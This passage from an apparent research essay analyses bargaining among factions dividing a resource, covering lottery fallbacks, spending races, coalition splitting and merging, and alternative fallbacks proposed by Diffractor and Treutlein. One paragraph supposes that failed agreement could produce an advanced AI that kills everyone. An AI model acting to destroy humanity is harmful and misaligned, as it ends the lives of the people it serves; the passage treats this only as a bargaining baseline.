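Both would be better off if neither spent anything, since each would still have an even chance. But if one spends nothing, the other could almost certainly win by spending a little. With three parties, the total loss is 67, and with ten it is 90. The loss also grows if spending has more effect on who wins. If each party's chance is proportional to the square of its spending, two parties spend 50 each, which together equals the whole prize.

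A deal for proportional shares doesn't stop parties from spending to shift the odds. A party that would have spent to raise its chance of taking everything now spends to raise its guaranteed share. With linear utility, the incentive is equally strong in both cases, so the deal avoids the losses from the final fight but doesn't reduce what parties spend beforehand. Hostile values strengthen the incentive. In the example where B wants to hurt A, each percentage point of probability moves about 1.5 units of the resource instead of 1.

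Using the odds from an earlier date removes the reward for spending after that date, as long as everyone expects the agreement to hold. Suppose both parties think there is an 80 percent chance that the old even odds will determine the shares and a 20 percent chance that the real contest will. Each then spends 5, compared with 25 if they had no confidence in the agreement.

The date on which the odds are measured also has to come as a surprise. If the parties learn today that next year's odds will count, they will try to fit the whole race for power into this year. Choosing a past date avoids that, but the parties would then compete to influence the choice, and a faction that had grown since a proposed date would resist it. People who expected similar lotteries in the future would also have a reason to build up their strength before anyone knew what the contest was about.

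If an arbiter estimates the odds from visible signs of strength, the parties may spend money on looking strong. For example, a coalition could buy rockets it has no use for because the arbiter counts them. Similarly, if shares depend on headcount, a faction could increase its share by creating more members, which would be especially easy if digital minds counted as people and it could copy them.

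Fixed odds discourage some worthwhile effort. A small movement might improve its chances by persuading people with good arguments. Tomasik's movement to reduce wild-animal suffering, for example, would gain less from this if its share already depended on its past strength.

### Splitting and merging

If a faction splits without changing its total chance of winning, the split matters only when there is a surplus to divide. In the hostile-values example, the surplus is 49.5 units. If B splits into two organisations with the same aims, each with a 25 percent chance of winning, the plain Nash solution gives them a combined two thirds of the surplus instead of half, and B's total rises from about 75 to 83.5 units. A could split too, and both sides might keep splitting. If the Nash solution is weighted by the probabilities of winning, B gets about 75 units however many organisations it forms.

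Even with weights, a faction can gain by splitting if the split changes what some winners would do. Suppose B, which can truthfully say that it wishes A no harm, hands 10 percentage points of its 50 percent chance of winning to an offshoot that wants to hurt A but otherwise shares B's aims. A's fallback drops from 50 to 40 units, and B and the offshoot together get about 55.

Mergers can change the result in the same way. The groups that wanted bliss and wisdom gained by pooling their chances against the paperclip makers, because the merger improved what each could expect from the lottery. Weighting each group by its chance of winning wouldn't have prevented this, since weights only affect the division of what remains. This kind of merger is less troubling than a cruel offshoot, because the two groups really would cooperate after a victory.

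### Fallbacks that don't use a lottery

Diffractor suggests a fallback in which each side's plan is its best response to the other's. If the talks fail, neither side wishes it had chosen a different plan, so the plans aren't bluffs. The sides could also coordinate through a shared random signal, as drivers do with a traffic light, as long as neither side would gain by ignoring it. They then split the surplus evenly.

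This excludes threats that a party would regret carrying out, but there are usually many such fallbacks, and some favour one side. With three or more parties, it is also unclear what an alliance could expect, because that depends on whether the parties outside it fight each other or form their own alliance. Diffractor presents the idea as a direction for further work, not a solution. A reader suggested using what actually happens when negotiations break down, but noted that nobody observes the conflicts people avoid.

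A sincere fallback can also reward hostility more than the lottery does. Suppose A and B each hold half the resource and B enjoys hurting A. Under the sincere fallback, B is certain to hurt A if the talks fail, whereas in the lottery B hurts A only if B wins. A's sincere fallback is therefore worth −50, and B gets everything.

Treutlein shows a different problem with using a Nash equilibrium as the fallback when there are three parties. In equilibrium, each acts alone and they get 5, 5 and 15. If the first two cooperate, they get 8 each and the third gets 5. No available agreement gives the first two at least 8 each and the third at least 15, so an agreement that guarantees everyone their equilibrium payoff will fail if the first two can leave and cooperate with each other.

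Treutlein suggests a fallback that takes such alliances into account. Each party would get the best result it could secure if the others formed any alliances they liked and made the efficient deals that were worst for it, without threatening anyone. In this example, the third party's fallback drops from 15 to 5, and the plain Nash solution then gives the three parties 7, 7 and 11. This brings the first two closer to what they can get together, but they would still do better by leaving.

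The fallback could also be the death of everyone, which would be realistic if people who failed to agree on how to use advanced AI were likely to end up with an AI that killed them all. To keep hostile preferences from affecting the result, the parties can bargain in two rounds. In the first, each person's utility function is modified to treat everyone else's experiences as already being exactly what that person wants them to be. If B wants A to suffer, B gains nothing by hurting A, because B's modified function already counts A as suffering. The outcome of this round becomes the fallback for the second, in which people bargain with their real preferences. They can still make trades about each other's lives, for example by each removing from their own private utopia something the other finds horrible.

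The table shows how B's share of the resource depends on the fallback when only B can do harm. For the sincere equilibrium, each party already holds half the resource. For the last row, death is worth as much to each party as getting nothing.

| Fallback | B threatens harm it doesn't want | B really wants the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery over the winners' favourite options | 50% | 75% |
| Lottery in which winners can commit to threats | 75% | 75% |
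| Sincere equilibrium | 50% | 100% |
| Everyone's death, with two rounds | 50% | 50% |

The two-round procedure also gives the parties no reason to spend resources improving their odds of winning, since the odds don't enter the calculation. For the same reason, a likely winner would refuse these terms unless failed talks really would kill everyone.

People can manipulate this fallback as well. Someone could rule out a tolerable outcome by claiming it is worse than death, and if enough people did this, there might be no outcome left that everyone claimed to prefer to death. A person who sincerely wouldn't mind everyone dying would have a strong position without lying. Technology that can re-create experiences also makes it hard to separate one person's life from another's. B might want to live through an exact copy of A's suffering, which would count as B's own experience in the first round.

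Parties could also agree to rule out the worst outcomes before bargaining over anything else. Esteban and Sákovics observe that even countries at war accept limits, such as bans on bombing civilian targets or using particularly harmful weapons. Two factions that each feared what the other would do after a victory could promise not to harm the loser, then use the lottery to divide the resources. If only A is afraid, B has no reason to make that promise without getting something in return, because it would give up the 25 units it gains from its hostility.
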